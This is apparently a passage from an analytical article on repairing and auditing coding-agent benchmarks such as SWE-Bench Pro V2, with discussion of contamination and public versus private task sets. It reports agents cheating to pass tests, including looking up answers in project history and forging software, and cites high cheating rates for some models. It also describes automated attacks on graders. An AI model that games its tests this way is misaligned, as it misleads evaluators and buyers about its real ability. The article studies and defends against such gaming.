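To find the leaks, the team audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. A program looked for signs such as searches of the project's history, and a model judge labelled each pass as legitimate or unearned. An *unearned pass* is one that doesn't reflect the intended ability, whether the agent cheated or the grader accepted poor work. A second judge then argued for the opposite verdict. The team wants developers to publish the *integrity gap*, the share of passes that are unearned, beside their scores.

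The 73% cheating rate reported earlier for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro was up from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the same tasks. Fable 5.1 cheated far less, but it passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. A buyer who saw only the scores might have taken the lower score for a decline in ability.

Securing the grader requires the same kind of repeated attack. Claude Opus 5 had been able to exploit 295 tasks before Zeng and colleagues had a weaker model attack and repair the graders. Afterwards, 201 of those tasks (68.1%) withstood three new attacks. This is limited evidence, since an exploit that works one time in ten would fail three times in a row 73% of the time. But it is a large improvement for work that needed no human engineers, and Terminal-Bench has adopted an earlier version of the method.

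### What the repaired scores mean

Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the V2 tasks, failing four. The lowest-scoring of the 11 systems, built on Claude Haiku 5.5, resolved 87.2%. Every task was solved by at least one system, which is good evidence that none of the 642 is impossible.

Errors in the benchmark had caused some of the earlier failures. In a task from Flipt, a correct solution has to update a sample file that the tests also use. The old grader couldn't install its tests over the agent's version of the file, so it recorded a failure. This kind of conflict had caused 44 failed runs across Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and none failed this way after the repair. The team also looked at 27 tasks with corrected instructions. Before the corrections, 18 of these tasks had never been solved by any set-up, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them.

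The repair therefore removed a lot of false blame. Closing the network and grading in a clean copy also removed false credit for looking up answers or forging software. The repair did much less about false credit from weak tests, and nothing about memorised fixes. Opus 5's 99.4% score shows that it can nearly always pass these tests, but some of its 638 passing patches may still be incomplete.

V2 can no longer rank the strongest systems. To restore some separation, the team selected a Hard split of 51 tasks, each failed by at least two of five model families. Scores on this split range from 52.9% to 98.0%. It separates cheaper systems well but not the top four, because each task is worth about two points. The team edited 39 of the 51 instructions after choosing the tasks, so unclear wording may have made some tasks look harder than they were.

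The full set is still useful for other purposes. A company choosing a cheaper model can compare systems that score between 87% and 97% and trust that most failures are real. A coding agent's developer can run V2 after each update and investigate any failure on a task that all recent systems solve.

### Repairing old tasks or commissioning new ones

Scale AI repaired its benchmark, while OpenAI called for new ones written by experienced developers specifically to test models. OpenAI argues that people write issues and code changes to collaborate, often over long discussions. They don't intend the description, final code and tests to form a self-contained exercise, so OpenAI expects that turning them into one will keep producing mismatches.

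The number of faults in V2's table supports this argument, but repairing tasks takes much less work than building new ones. Cognition's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. At that rate, V2's 404 engineering hours would have produced about ten new tasks. The comparison leaves out the work of Scale's own staff and the cost of running the models, but these are unlikely to make up the difference.

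New tasks leave more room for improvement. The best model on FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 45.5%. A low top score isn't evidence of quality, though, because much of the apparent room for improvement on SWE-Bench Pro came from tasks that rejected correct work. Commissioning new tasks doesn't guarantee good tests either. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote all 113 of its tasks and graders from scratch. *TestJack* still rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined.

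The two approaches also overlap. FrontierCode's tasks start from real code changes, but Cognition replaced or altered the original solution in 80% of them, partly because closer review kept finding mistakes. In one case, an automated audit found a security hole in code the project had accepted.

Repair makes sense when a benchmark has many users and most of its faults lie in the instructions or the grading set-up. If the tests themselves are poor, or the leading systems already score near the ceiling, it is better to write new tasks. Scale AI has an interest in keeping its own benchmark in use, but it has published enough detail for others to judge the repair.

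### Public tasks or private ones

Anyone can check a benchmark's public tasks, but someone still has to act on the results. A reader's comment under the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole public set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. The commenter reported this to the maintainers and got no reply.

Public tasks can also end up in training data. OpenAI recommends putting them behind a password and adding *canary strings*, distinctive text that lets model developers find and remove the tasks before training. Scale Labs took SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks from projects with licences such as the GPL, which it expected to discourage developers from training on the code. These measures rely on developers' cooperation and do nothing about copies already in circulation.

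Keeping tasks private is a stronger but limited defence. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five kinds of leak and argue that a private test set prevents only the most direct. For example, an agent can still find an answer during the run. The categories are hard to apply, though, and people who used them to classify documents often disagreed.

Publishing tasks doesn't always inflate scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark outside coding, has a public and a private part. The 47 model set-ups tested did about equally well on both, and their scores on the two parts had a correlation of about 0.97. But the benchmark was new, so developers probably had little time to train on the public part. Repeating the comparison in a year would be more informative.

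*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that if nobody outside a company knows how it chose its private tasks, a better score may reflect a favourable choice of tasks. Private code is also expensive to obtain, so the sets can be very small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from code licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 38.8%. Each system attempted every task eight times, but that doesn't make up for having so few tasks. The standard error from the choice of tasks alone could be as high as 15 points.

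Benchmark makers can decide separately whether to write new tasks and whether to publish them. DeepSWE's tasks are both new and public, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page gives the results for each task as well as the totals. A maker can also publish most of the tasks and keep some private. Epoch AI released 22 of the 25 programs in MirrorCode, where agents write new versions of existing software, and kept three as a private test. Outsiders can then check the method on the public tasks, and a model that does much worse on the private ones may have been optimised for the public ones. Three programs can reveal only a large difference, so makers should hold back more if possible.

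### The audit trail

Ganhotra proposes that none of these benchmarks should have a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would accompany the score and include the hidden requirements and the second score on a cleaner subset, both mentioned earlier. It would also record how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, how the maker limited leaks and how much uncertainty remains.

The norm would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE (Internal), against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how they were checked. Readers can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain comes from better engineering or from tasks that happen to suit the newer model. A company could keep such tasks secret and still publish the number of tasks, the grader's error rates and an outside reviewer's findings.

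OpenAI's public audits also fall short of the norm. The company published its conclusions about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else could drop the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. The V2 team released the repaired tasks and counted each kind of fault. It recommends that maintainers number their releases and publish every grade.

Some benchmark makers now report how their benchmarks compare with the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through the checklist's three parts and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its own main gap. These reports are self-assessments, but they give critics specific claims to test.

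A record also has to stay current, because a benchmark can break without anyone changing it. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser stopped working after websites changed their layout. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. Running the reference solutions every month would catch many such faults.

Maintenance can't keep a benchmark useful for every purpose. Its maker should repair or withdraw it when the leading systems' remaining failures are mostly caused by flaws in the benchmark. When those failures are real but very few, as on V2, the maker can stop using the benchmark to rank the best systems and keep it for testing cheaper systems and new releases.
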